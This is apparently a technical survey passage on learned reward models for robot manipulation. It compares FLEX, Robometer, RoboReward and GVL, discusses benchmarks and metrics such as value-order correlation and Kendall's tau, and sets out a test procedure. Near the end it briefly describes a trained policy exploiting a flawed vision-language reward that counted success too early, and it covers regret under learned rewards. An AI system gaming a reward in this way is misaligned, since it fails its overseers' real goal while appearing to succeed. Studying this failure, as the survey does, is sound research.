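The person can also correct the robot after it does something wrong. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a successor to GIFT and ALGAE that edits the reward's features in response to typed corrections. If the person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance to the laptop as a feature, generalise it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature such as the distance to a bowl. The robot then refits the reward's weights to demonstrations. FLEX therefore changes the reward itself, while GIFT changes only the description of the scene.

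The researchers compared FLEX with three alternatives on a small grid, using GPT-4o throughout and the same scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Correction requires only adding | Correction requires only generalising | Correction requires all three edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| One request for a complete new feature list | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| ALGAE, which only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
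| Removing features from an exhaustive list | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

Generalising was the hardest single edit for FLEX and for both methods limited to one kind of edit. The method in the second row used the same language model without the separate steps and did much worse, so breaking the problem into steps helps, as it seems to in GIFT. The task was easier than it would be in a home because each object came with a list of properties, such as "metal" and "electronic" for both the laptop and the phone. The model had to pick the right property from the list but didn't have to generate it.

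In a user study, 12 people gave five corrections in each of three tasks, such as carrying coffee past electronics. They rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than ALGAE (p = 0.006) and than a method that removes features from a full list (p = 0.031). The researchers told participants which preference to teach, so the study shows that people can communicate an ordinary preference, but not that FLEX can learn an unusual one. The researchers acknowledge that a language model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. They also did not compare FLEX with GIFT, so it is unclear which handles new objects better.

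The toothbrush could be such a case, since some painters use an old one to spatter paint and would want it in the bag. GIFT would probably label it a distractor unless the demonstrations included one. With FLEX, the painter could type "pack the toothbrush too", but the generalising step might then extend the preference to the toothpaste.

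## Using a general-purpose reward model instead

A general-purpose reward model is a single network that takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the clay in the bag", and returns a score. Unlike GIFT, it doesn't need names for the objects in the scene, a reward already fitted to the person's demonstrations, or features that still apply in the new scene. It also doesn't match the new scene to an old one, so how well it scores the new scene depends entirely on what it learned from its training data.

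Most large collections of robot video contain successful demonstrations without scores, so developers have to create the scores, and many of the examples of failure, themselves. How they do this largely determines which new situations the reward model can judge.

### Four ways to score a video

| Model | Input | What it learns to predict | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Video frames and an instruction | Time elapsed in a successful video, falling when the video runs backwards | Progress at each frame |
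| RoboReward | A whole video and an instruction | A grade for how the attempt ended | One grade from 1 to 5 |
| Robometer | Eight frames from one or two videos, and an instruction | Progress, success, and which of two attempts is better | Progress and success at each frame, plus a preference if there are two videos |
| GVL | Shuffled frames and an instruction | Nothing new; it uses an existing model | Progress at each frame |

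ReWiND labels each frame of a successful video by its position in the video. Frame t of a video with T frames gets a target of t/T, so in a ten-frame video of a robot packing clay, frame 4 gets 0.4 and frame 8 gets 0.8. To imitate failure, the training procedure plays part of the video backwards. For example, it might show frames 1 to 8 and then 7, 6 and 5, with targets that fall back to 0.5. Only the first frame has a position marker. Liang, Lin and colleagues explain that this keeps the network from using the frame number to predict progress.

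These labels take almost no effort to produce, but they assume that progress is steady. If the robot pauses from frame 4 to frame 7, the target still rises from 0.4 to 0.7. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that real progress can jump when the robot completes a subgoal and then stay flat while it searches or lines something up.

RoboReward grades the final state. A grade of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement unmet, and 5 means that the robot met every requirement. Its developers gave demonstrations a 5 and added real attempts that people had scored, all from one type of robot. They then made further examples from the successful videos in two ways:

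- They cut videos short, so that the robot stops partway through the task.
- They kept the video and changed the instruction. If the robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove, "place pepper in the shelf" earns partial credit and "clean the pot on the stove" earns none.

Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, rejected examples whose grade didn't fit. The developers fine-tuned the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on about 45,000 examples.

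Robometer starts from the same 4-billion-parameter model and adds up three losses:

loss = comparison loss + progress loss + success loss

The progress targets are again t/T. The success target is 1 once the task is finished and 0 before. The comparison loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues pair a better attempt with a worse one at the same task, a video of the instructed task with a video of another task, and a normal video with a rewound one. A failed attempt that nobody has scored gets no progress target, but it can still serve as the worse video in a pair, so the network can learn from it.

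The researchers also had to correct the timing, because operators often keep recording after the task is finished. They watched ten videos from each source, estimated when the task was done (typically 80% to 95% of the way through), and counted later frames as complete. Where the endings varied too much, they used the videos only for comparisons.

GVL uses an existing vision-language model, with no reward training. It shows the model the frames in random order, asks how complete the task is in each, and puts the answers back in sequence. The order is random because the model could otherwise give each frame a higher number than the last.

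### What the labels teach

RoboReward tested its artificial examples by leaving them out of the smaller model's training data. The figures are the average error in grades, so lower is better.

| Training data | Whole test set | Real, human-scored attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.45 | 0.80 |

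*RoboReward* concludes that the artificial examples are necessary for broad generalisation. This is only partly convincing, because the developers built much of the test set with the same two techniques, and the artificial examples made no difference on real attempts. The experiment shows that the model learns the distinctions in its labels, but not that these distinctions help it recognise natural failures on other robots.

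Liang and colleagues ran a similar test with two measures. The first is the correlation between the score and the frame number in successful videos. A clock would get a perfect 1 on this measure, so it says little about whether the model understands the task. The second, Kendall's τ, uses the final scores of failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

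If ties count as half right, pairwise accuracy is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.64 is an accuracy of 82% and a τ of 0 is chance level (50%).

| Robometer's training | Correlation with frame number | τ | Average gap between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

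Adding failed attempts improved the ranking without changing the correlation, so a model can track progress well in a successful video and still be poor at recognising failure. The low correlation in the first row comes almost entirely from a two-armed Trossen robot that was missing from the training data. On that robot, the correlation was 0.20 with progress labels alone and 0.90 once comparisons were added. This result is based on only 27 trajectories, but it suggests that progress labels alone can transfer badly to a new robot body.

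Rewound video was surprisingly useful. Without it, τ fell to 0.48, compared with 0.56 without the pairs of different tasks. But it is an odd model of failure because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues note, a real setback, such as dropping an object, unfolds forwards in time. When a video of a robot lowering clay into a bag runs backwards, the clay rises back out in the gripper instead of falling. Still, Robometer sharply lowered its score in one example where a robot dropped a marker, so it can recognise at least some real setbacks.

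The training set of more than a million trajectories has fewer failures than its size suggests. About 140,000 trajectories, or 13%, come from collections that mix good and bad attempts, and nearly three quarters of those are simulated. The total also counts some recordings several times. For instance, the researchers divided 34,098 long recordings from one robot into subtasks, which produced 216,911 trajectories.

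The choice of training pairs may also explain Robometer's trouble with wrong objects. In Liang and colleagues' tests, when one video matched the instruction and the other showed a different task, Robometer picked the matching video 98% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' test, where the video stayed the same and only the object in the instruction changed, it did little better than chance. Videos of different tasks usually differ in much more than the object, and in half of Robometer's training pairs of this kind, the two videos come from different data sets. The network can therefore often choose correctly without checking which object the robot picked up. RoboReward's examples with changed instructions make up only about 4% of Robometer's training data.

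Robometer's performance depends on more than its labels. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network on Robometer's data with the progress and comparison losses, and its τ was 0.01. Most of Robometer's information about objects and instructions probably comes from the vision-language model it started from.

### The developers' tests on new tasks, scenes and robots

RoboReward's test set contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and people checked every grade. No task description appears in both the training and test data. But the training and test videos come from the same collections, so the test set mainly tests new tasks, not new rooms or robots.

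The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had the lowest average error of 22 models, at 0.67 of a grade. GPT-5 mini came second with 0.69, and Qwen3-VL without the extra training had 0.89. The general models in this comparison date from 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current ones. RoboReward's error also varied widely. On data from one two-armed robot, it was 1.39, more than twice its average.

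Liang and colleagues collected new videos at three universities to test unfamiliar scenes and camera angles, and they report that no model in the comparison had trained on them. The reported size of this test set varies. The main text of the preprint and Liang and colleagues' conference version both give 976 trajectories from six embodiments, counting human hands as one. An appendix to the preprint lists 571 from five robot bodies, and Liang, Lin and colleagues repeat that number. The released data set, *rbm-1m-ood-eval*, has 1,160 videos from eleven sources, one of them labelled as human. Its description marks six of the eleven as evaluation sources, and the 571 trajectories come from the same six. The larger counts therefore probably include extra recordings, and the scores below, which Liang and colleagues break down by those six sources, were probably computed from the 571.

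| Model | Correlation with frame number | τ | Equivalent pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 | 60% |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 | 51% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.47 | 73% |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 | 78% |
| Robometer, full training data | 0.94 | 0.64 | 82% |

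Robometer's method gives a modest gain over RoboReward on the same data, and its larger data set adds a little more. The comparison puts the other models at a disadvantage. Liang and colleagues ran all of them, and ReWiND's network was originally designed for small data sets. They also asked RoboReward for a score at every frame, although its developers trained it to grade finished attempts. GPT-5 mini's poor result with GVL reflects that prompting method as much as the model, since the model did well at grading whole attempts in RoboReward's test.

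Robometer did not do obviously worse on new robot bodies. Its τ was 0.87 on the SO-101 arm and 0.57 on the Trossen, neither of which was in its training data, compared with 0.63 and 0.57 on two sets of videos from the Franka arm, which was well represented. The tasks differed between robots, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the body, but it fits Liu and colleagues' finding that changing the robot matters less than slightly changing the instruction.

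Robometer did less well on RoboFAC, a collection of robot failures and corrections from 53 real and simulated scenes. Without further training, its τ was 0.44 and its correlation with frame number was 0.65, so its 82% accuracy in one set of new scenes may not carry over to another. Fine-tuning on RoboFAC's 11,000 trajectories raised τ to 0.80, while fine-tuning the original vision-language model in the same way gave only 0.10. A form of fine-tuning that needs only one graphics processor worked almost as well on Robometer, which makes it a good starting point for someone who has local data.

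### What an instruction leaves out

A general-purpose reward model is much more convenient than matching objects to a personal reward. The user doesn't have to demonstrate the task, list the objects or choose features, and can ask for a different task by typing a new sentence. GIFT can reuse a packing reward when clay replaces a paintbrush, but it can't turn that reward into one for folding a towel. A general-purpose model can produce scores for both tasks, though they may not be accurate.

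The disadvantage is that instructions rarely specify how a particular person wants the task done. Suppose the instruction is "put the coffee on the desk", and the robot can carry the cup over a laptop or around it. Both attempts end with the coffee on the desk, so each would get a 5 under RoboReward's grading rules. If both were demonstrations in Robometer's training data, their progress targets would both rise to 1. Comparisons between attempts can train Robometer to rank a clean attempt above a clumsy one, but they reflect a general standard of quality, and the labels don't identify whose preference they represent.

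Zhang and colleagues note that language often leaves out physical details, especially in long tasks. A goal image or demonstration specifies more of these details but makes the score more sensitive to how the scene looks.

Some of the missing detail can go into the instruction. In one task in Robometer's test set, the robot must move a computer mouse while avoiding another object. When a robot made coffee in another example, Robometer's progress score stalled or fell with a brief instruction and rose consistently with one that described the steps. This works for preferences that people can put into words, but less well when, for example, someone would recognise the right distance from a hot stove without being able to give it in centimetres.

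Fine-tuning is another option, but RoboFAC's labels concern success and failure, not one person's preferences. RAPL changed a real robot's behaviour with 20 rankings from its user. It is unclear whether Robometer could learn a personal preference from so few rankings.

Video also limits what any of these models can judge. Robometer cannot detect contact forces or how firm a grasp is until something visible happens, and its developers did not train it to recognise safety-critical states. It receives eight frames at a time, however long the attempt has lasted. After 40 seconds, the frames are nearly six seconds apart, so the cup could pass over the laptop between two frames.

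### Choosing between the two

| What changes | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, the room or the robot's body | General-purpose model | Its training data covers many of each |
| The task, if a sentence can describe it | General-purpose model | A personal reward would need new demonstrations |
| The objects, when the person has shown their purpose but not stated it | Matching by intent | The instruction would have to name the right object already |
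| Which objects need protection, such as a camera in place of a laptop | Matching by intent | The general-purpose model may give full marks to a risky route |
| One detail of the instruction, such as the object or its destination | Neither without a separate check | General-purpose models often miss such changes, and a personal reward may have no feature for them |

This assumes the personal reward is good. If nobody has tested it outside the room where the person gave the demonstrations, the general-purpose model may be the safer choice even for familiar objects.

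The two can also work together. For the art class, a language model could infer the purpose from the demonstrations, pick out the clay and write the instruction "put the clay in the bag". The general-purpose model would then score progress, and a separate object detector would confirm that the robot is holding the clay. The personal reward could rank the successful attempts. For coffee, it could score an attempt higher for staying well away from the laptop, a difference that a task-completion score would probably not reflect.

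## Testing whether the reward agrees with people in the new setting

Someone has to check that the score for packing the art-class bag ranks attempts on the new table as the person would, whether it comes from GIFT, a general-purpose model or a mix of the two. High accuracy on the old table isn't enough, because rewards that agree on every training scene can disagree once the objects change. Several large tests of robot reward models published in 2026 are useful for designing this check, partly because they found that some convenient measures made poor rewards look good.

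### Holding out the change that matters

The test scenes should contain the change the robot will meet, and that change should be absent from the training data. If the change is a new object such as the clay, no video of clay should have influenced the reward, even through the choice of a threshold or the wording of a prompt. Splitting the recordings at random doesn't achieve this, because the same lump of clay on the same table ends up in both the training and test sets. Public reward models need particular care. For instance, RoboReward's training data include attempts from *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which evaluators compare robot policies on tasks of their own choosing, so RoboArena videos are not a fair test of RoboReward.

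Each kind of change needs its own test set and its own result. Suppose a reward ranks 270 of 300 pairs correctly in new rooms but only 25 of 50 with new objects. The pooled accuracy is 84%, although the reward does no better than guessing on new objects. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in RoboValue by changing either the robot or the surroundings, never both, and comparing each result with the standard setting.

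The test set should also include failures that resemble success. Liang, Lin and colleagues built a test set called RRM-Bench-1K around four difficult cases, which are easy to translate to the packing task:

| Case | Example on the packing table | What a poor reward may respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Motion without its effect | The gripper closes beside the clay, moves to the bag and opens, empty | The packing movement |
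| Broken constraint | The robot packs the toothbrush, or puts the clay down next to the bag | A clean grasp and release |
| Lost achievement | The robot packs the clay, then knocks the bag over and the clay rolls out | The earlier success |
| Hidden evidence | The arm blocks the camera's view of the bag | Whatever is still visible |

Some kinds of failure are rare in ordinary recordings. Liang, Lin and colleagues' videos contain 1,702 one-second steps in which a robot lost progress, but only 54 of these followed a placement at the wrong destination and only 66 followed the loss of something already achieved. Most of the rest were failed attempts and drops. A tester therefore has to search for the rare cases or stage them.

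Liu and colleagues had operators stage and record groups of attempts that began with the same kind of error. The robot then carried on regardless, fixed the error, or tried to fix it and failed. A good score should fall after the error, rise during a repair, and then rise or fall with the outcome. In the standard setting, no model got the complete pattern right more than 39% of the time.

### Collecting the comparisons

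People should compare two attempts at the same task from the same starting position, without knowing which policy produced which. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) used this method, allowed ties, and found that requiring a written reason made people's answers more accurate. The reasons can later show where the reward differs from the person's judgment, for example on spills rather than on which object to pack. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), which evaluated generated robot videos, had several people judge each sample and asked them about task success separately from overall preference.

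A learned reward should be tested on the same kind of output that the robot will use. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) compared several models with human ratings on 1,000 test examples and found that their judgements of pairs agreed with people more closely than their scores for single attempts did. For the best small model, the correlation was 0.55 for pairs and 0.42 for single attempts. A good result on pairs may therefore overstate how well the model's single scores would work as a reward.

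Using more pairs also makes the accuracy estimate more precise. With 100 independent pairs and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The margin is larger with ten pairs from each of ten scenes, because one odd object or camera angle can affect all ten pairs from its scene.

### Value-order correlation and the clock

Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so many papers instead report value-order correlation (VOC), the correlation between score and frame number used in the Robometer tests above. VOC requires no human labels beyond knowing that the attempt succeeded.

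Suppose a robot lifts the clay, drops it, picks it up again and packs it. The table compares an accurate progress score with a clock, which scores each frame by the fraction of the video that has elapsed.

| Score | On the table | Lifted | Dropped | Lifted again | In the bag | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate progress | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Clock | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

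The clock gets a perfect VOC because its output is time itself, while the accurate score loses marks for registering the drop. (The result here is 0.90 whether the correlation uses the scores themselves, as Liang, Lin and colleagues do, or only their rank order, as Liu and colleagues do. In general the two versions differ, so VOC figures from different papers may not be comparable.)

Real models can behave much like the clock. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), which introduced GVL, found that when frames weren't shuffled, GVL's scores formed only a few straight rising lines. But a high VOC doesn't prove that a model is only tracking time. *UR-VC* (2026) describes a progress estimate for handling cloth that falls when a slipping grasp brings back wrinkles, yet still has a correlation of 0.98 with elapsed time. VOC is too insensitive to brief setbacks to distinguish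 such an estimate from one that only tracks time.

To detect scores that only track elapsed time, Liu and colleagues play a successful video forwards and then backwards as one sequence. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. Their measure, Cycle-VOC, averages the score's correlation with the correct direction in each half. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 for the first half and −1 for the second, so its average is 0. One version of TOPReward, which scores the probability that a language model would call the task complete, had a VOC of 0.94 but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. Robometer had a VOC of 0.86 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.89.

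Robometer's good result is only partly reassuring because its training included reversed videos, which don't look like real setbacks. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses a more natural test, checking whether the score drops and then recovers around retries that annotators marked in real attempts.

Kendall's τ, which the previous section used to compare final scores, avoids the clock problem. Suppose a person ranks three attempts as success, partial success and failure, and the reward gives them 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6. Two of the three pairs are in the right order and one is wrong, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A clock gives every finished attempt a score of 1, so all the pairs are ties and τ is 0. However, τ covers only the end of each attempt, so a reward can rank finished attempts perfectly and still give misleading scores along the way.

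### Comparing rewards with human judgements

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy compared three reward models with the human judgements in RoboArena. They used 723 tasks, each with two to six attempts that an evaluator had scored from 0 to 100. The models were ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine, which also received a goal image from a successful attempt. The researchers summed each model's rewards over all the frames of an attempt and counted how often the totals put a pair of attempts in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

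On picking and placing objects, the three models agreed with the evaluators on 72% to 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was in the low to mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and 52% to 62% for using tools.

The paper's examples suggest that the models can reward progress towards the goal even when the attempt includes something the person would object to. In one, the instruction was to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave high rewards. In another, a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some over the edge, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising. VOC wouldn't detect this problem, because even an ideal progress score would rise for most of each video.

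### Shift, difficulty or video length

The fall from 77% to 52% is not clear evidence of distribution shift. Tool use may be less common in the training data, but it is also harder to judge. The test didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task, so it can't separate the two explanations. A test that could do so would need four results, such as these invented ones:

| Task | Familiar scene | New scene | Loss from the new scene |
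|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 76% | 74% | 2 points |
| Tool use | 64% | 55% | 9 points |

Most of the gap between the tasks would exist even without a shift, though the shift would also do more damage on the harder task.

RoboValue provides part of such a comparison. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine, successful attempts outscored failed ones 80% of the time in the standard setting, 80% with another robot and 72% in changed surroundings. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 90%, 90% and 89%. A change of setting could therefore explain some of the errors of the models that Tian, Wu and Bajcsy tested, but it seems to matter less for the best current models. Difficulty looks like the larger factor to measure next, since even a strong model can be equally bad at judging attempts with familiar and unfamiliar tools.

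Some pairs may also be harder to order than others. The order is obvious when one picking attempt succeeds and another misses the object, but if every attempt to wipe a whiteboard is poor, the evaluator may separate them by only a few points out of 100. The test counts both kinds of pair equally. The sample is also small. If each of the 47 tool-use tasks supplied one pair, an accuracy of 57% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Many tasks supplied more than one pair, but pairs from the same task are not independent.

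Adding up the rewards can also favor longer videos, because GVL and ReWiND reward each frame according to an estimate of how good the situation is. Suppose attempt A succeeds in 20 frames, with its reward rising steadily from 0.05 to 1. Attempt B's reward rises at the same rate to 0.5, then stays there for another 30 frames because the robot is stuck. B's total is 17.75 and A's is 10.5, even though only A succeeded.

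| Way of scoring | A: succeeds in 20 frames | B: gets stuck, 40 frames | Preferred attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over all frames | 10.5 | 17.75 | B |
| Average over frames | 0.53 | 0.44 | A |
| Final frame | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |

If failed attempts tend to run until time is up, total reward would favour them, and some of the apparent disagreement with people would come from the scoring. The problem disappears if all attempts last equally long, or if the rewards measure changes in progress, which add up to the net progress. The paper doesn't describe a correction for length. Rescoring the same videos with averages and final frames would be easy, and until someone does it, the exact accuracies deserve some caution. Liang and colleagues guarded against a related problem in Robometer by cutting both videos in a comparison to eight frames, so that the network could not use length as a sign of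 quality.

### Adding examples of failure

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy argue that reward models are too optimistic because they have seen too little bad robot behaviour. To test this, they added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, in three forms:

- **Text.** A language model summarised the evaluators' comments on each task, for example that the robot grasps the right object but fails to release it. This made little or no difference.
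- **Text and video.** Adding frames from real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where the failures are easy to see. It did not help with tool use.
- **Text, video and dense labels.** Adding a reward for each frame of a failure raised accuracy by about 10%, even on pouring and tool use.

The researchers generated the dense labels with GVL instead of collecting them from people. They ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of rewards that put the pair in the order the evaluator preferred, and used the rewards for the worse attempt as the example. The method takes little human effort because one human preference can produce a frame-by-frame label. However, only the total has to be right, so the labels could put a penalty at the wrong moment.

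The failure examples came from the same tasks as the test. The paper mentions excluding from the evaluation the attempts that supplied Robo-Dopamine's goal images, but doesn't mention a similar step for the failure videos. The results are good evidence that a model can use examples of failure from the task it is tested on, but weaker evidence that examples from one task would help with another. For someone packing for an art class, this suggests recording some failures on the new table and keeping them separate from the test videos.

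The paper answers four alternative views:

- Models trained on internet data have already seen plenty of accidents. The reply is that those examples rarely show robots and carry no human judgement about which robot behaviour to penalise.
- The real problem is that video omits force, touch and sound. The reply is that people judge these attempts well without such signals.
- Models should report their uncertainty, which would make costly failure data unnecessary. The reply is that a model that has seen only good behaviour gives little basis for estimating how often it will accept bad behaviour.
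- Robots should use rewards that a program can verify, such as formal rules about the order of events. The reply is that such rules are hard to write for open-ended settings, though they could complement a learned reward.

The second reply is the least convincing. RoboArena's evaluators ran the robots themselves, so they probably saw more than the cameras recorded. A fairer comparison would have people judge only the videos that the model receives. If people's accuracy also fell on tool use, information missing from the videos would explain at least part of the model's drop.

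### Tracking progress through real failures

Liang, Lin and colleagues' test, RRM-Bench-1K, checks the score second by second against what happened. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed, failed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a progress curve that falls when the robot loses progress. The curve measures the state of the task, not people's preferences, so a clumsy success and a graceful one get the same final value.

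The researchers tested 27 reward models and general-purpose models. For each second in which the true curve changed, they checked whether the model's score moved in the same direction. The last column below gives the F1 score for lost progress.

| Model | VOC | Kendall's τ, final scores | F1 on lost progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Flora | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
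| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

VOC is a poor predictor of how well a model detects lost progress, which the last column reports as an F1 score. VLAC-Cut, which trained on attempts with setbacks and recoveries, has the lowest VOC in the table but detects lost progress better than Flora, Robometer or RoboReward. All the F1 scores are low. Progress fell in about 10% of the steps, so a model that predicted a loss at every step would get an F1 of 0.18, and five of the 18 specialised models with a single camera scored lower. Robometer's 0.21 is barely better, despite its good result on reversed videos.

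The models fail in different ways. RoboReward has only five grades, and its output stayed the same in about three quarters of the steps. Most specialised models raised many false alarms. When GPT-6.1 Sol was given the whole video in order, 74% of the losses it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of all losses. When it compared two neighbouring frames, it detected 36% of losses, and 33% of its reports were correct. The results therefore depend on how the model is queried, so a tester should use the same prompt and frame rate that the robot will use.

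### Why finished attempts are easier to rank

The same models did much better at judging whole attempts. In 28 tasks where the attempts differed in how much the robot completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. When the researchers kept the 10% of all attempts with the highest final scores, 100% of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were full successes, compared with the 47% that would be expected from a random selection.

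Ranking is easier than tracking partly because it needs only one judgement per attempt, and the attempts often end in visibly different states. A ranking can be right even if the score rose at the wrong moment or missed a drop that the robot later corrected. Tracking requires a correct response to each small change, and the common training labels do little to train a model for this because they rise steadily with time. A model can do well at one and badly at the other. RoboReward was among the best at filtering but was the worst specialised model at detecting losses.

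This makes current models more useful for choosing among recorded attempts than for rewarding every step. But even final scores need checking on failures that resemble success. Of 34 failed attempts with a missing effect or a broken constraint, Flora gave 3% a final score matching that of a typical full success, and Robometer gave 9% such a score. VLAC-Cut, the best specialised model at detecting lost progress, did so for 50%.

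### Wrong destinations and hidden views

Unlike dropping an object, putting it in the wrong place looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, a robot released a product into the wrong basket, and the progress score given by Claude Opus 5.5 rose to its maximum.

The general-purpose models reported a loss much more often than usual after drops and failed releases, but barely more often than usual after wrong placements. Robometer did better, but no model detected more than half of the wrong placements. The differences between models are uncertain because there were only 54 wrong-placement steps, but the general weakness is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that many models miss a changed object in the instruction. For the art class, a tester should include attempts where the clay ends up beside the bag or in someone else's bag.

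Hiding the decisive camera view made 24 of 26 models less accurate at judging the direction of change. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which couldn't see inside the drawer. Scoring a success too low is a safer error than scoring a failure as a success, but it would still discourage the right behaviour.

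Some videos showed nothing relevant to the task. When comparing neighbouring frames from these videos, six of the seven general-purpose models labelled 55% to 99% of steps as progress. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that no model they tested could indicate insufficient evidence. That is true of their test, but their prompt for pairs required a choice between better and worse, so it doesn't show that these models would fail to answer "can't tell" if they had the option. When the same models scored whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant on the uninformative views, which seems sensible, although the test counted it as wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can decline to answer, because one that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low.

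Using more cameras can make a learned reward more accurate. Four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved when they received the other cameras' views of the same attempt, and they did better with one poor view and two others than with a single good view. Flora, which received the views tiled into one image, did not improve.

### Disagreement between people, and simulated preferences

A reward can't agree with everyone if people disagree. Suppose each of two people gives the majority's answer with the same probability p, independently of the other. They agree with each other with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree on 80% of pairs, p is about 0.89, so a reward that always matched the majority would agree with either person only 89% of the time. If they agree on 60%, this ceiling falls to 72%. In the RoboArena comparison, the scores for each task came from one evaluator, so the ceiling for tool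 use is unknown. An accuracy of 62% would be poor if the ceiling were 95% but respectable if it were 72%.

Averaging people's answers makes sense when they want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, but not when they want different things, as half the participants did when they taught a robot how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person. If the robot will serve one person, the test should use that person's answers and repeat some pairs on another day to measure how consistent the answers are.

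Testing with simulated people avoids these complications, but that also makes the results less trustworthy. A simulated preference comes from a reward function that the researchers wrote, so it can't reflect anything they left out. Simulated people are still useful for finding mistakes in an algorithm before asking real people, and they let researchers compare the learned reward with a known true one.

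Even that comparison can mislead. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4) are equally close to those weights, each with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In one scene, the first estimate leads to a better path for the user, but when the goal moves, the second does.

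Wilde and Alonso-Mora sampled many simulated users and reward estimates, and measured how well each estimate's performance in one scene predicted its performance in another. The average correlation was 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for an arm serving drinks. Performance in a single test scene is therefore a weak predictor of performance in another, even when the features and the user's preferences stay the same. They suggest using several test scenes and perhaps choosing them to expose the reward's weaknesses.

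### A short test procedure

1. Write down what will change, and make a separate test set for each change, plus a control set from familiar scenes. Keep all the test objects and rooms out of training and prompt design.
2. For each set, record attempts in at least ten scenes if possible. Include clear successes and the four difficult cases, staging the rare ones.
3. Show people pairs with the same task and starting position, hide which policy made which, allow ties and "can't tell", and ask for a short reason. Let them see only the views the reward will receive, then show the full views for some pairs to find out what the cameras miss.
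4. Have at least two people judge a share of the pairs, or have the intended user judge some pairs twice. Report this agreement next to the reward's accuracy.
5. Score the attempts with the prompt, cameras and frame rate the robot will use. If totals, averages and final scores give different rankings, check whether video length is the cause.
6. Report pairwise accuracy or τ for each change and each kind of failure, with a margin of error based on the number of scenes. If the robot will use the score during an attempt, also report how often it detects lost progress and how often it raises a false alarm.
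7. Run a clock and a reward that gives random scores through the same test. If either comes close to the learned reward on some measure, don't rely on that measure.
8. Use simulated preferences to debug the procedure, and base the decision to deploy the reward on answers from real people.

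## Checking the reward before training a policy against it

The test procedure above uses previously recorded attempts. As the spinning Reacher arm showed, a reward can do well on recorded attempts and still teach a policy the wrong behaviour.

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated arm on a nut-assembly task and used a vision-language model to judge success from video. The model often labeled the attempt a success as soon as the arm picked up the nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

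*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses mathematically how a learned reward's average error on its data relates to regret, which is how far a policy trained on that reward falls short of the best policy under the true one. If the data cover every possible step, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. An average error of 1% of the reward's range could mean small errors everywhere or completely wrong scores on 1% of the steps, and training may produce a policy that often takes those steps. Penalising the policy for departing from a reference policy does not solve the problem in general.

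### Training a new policy from scratch

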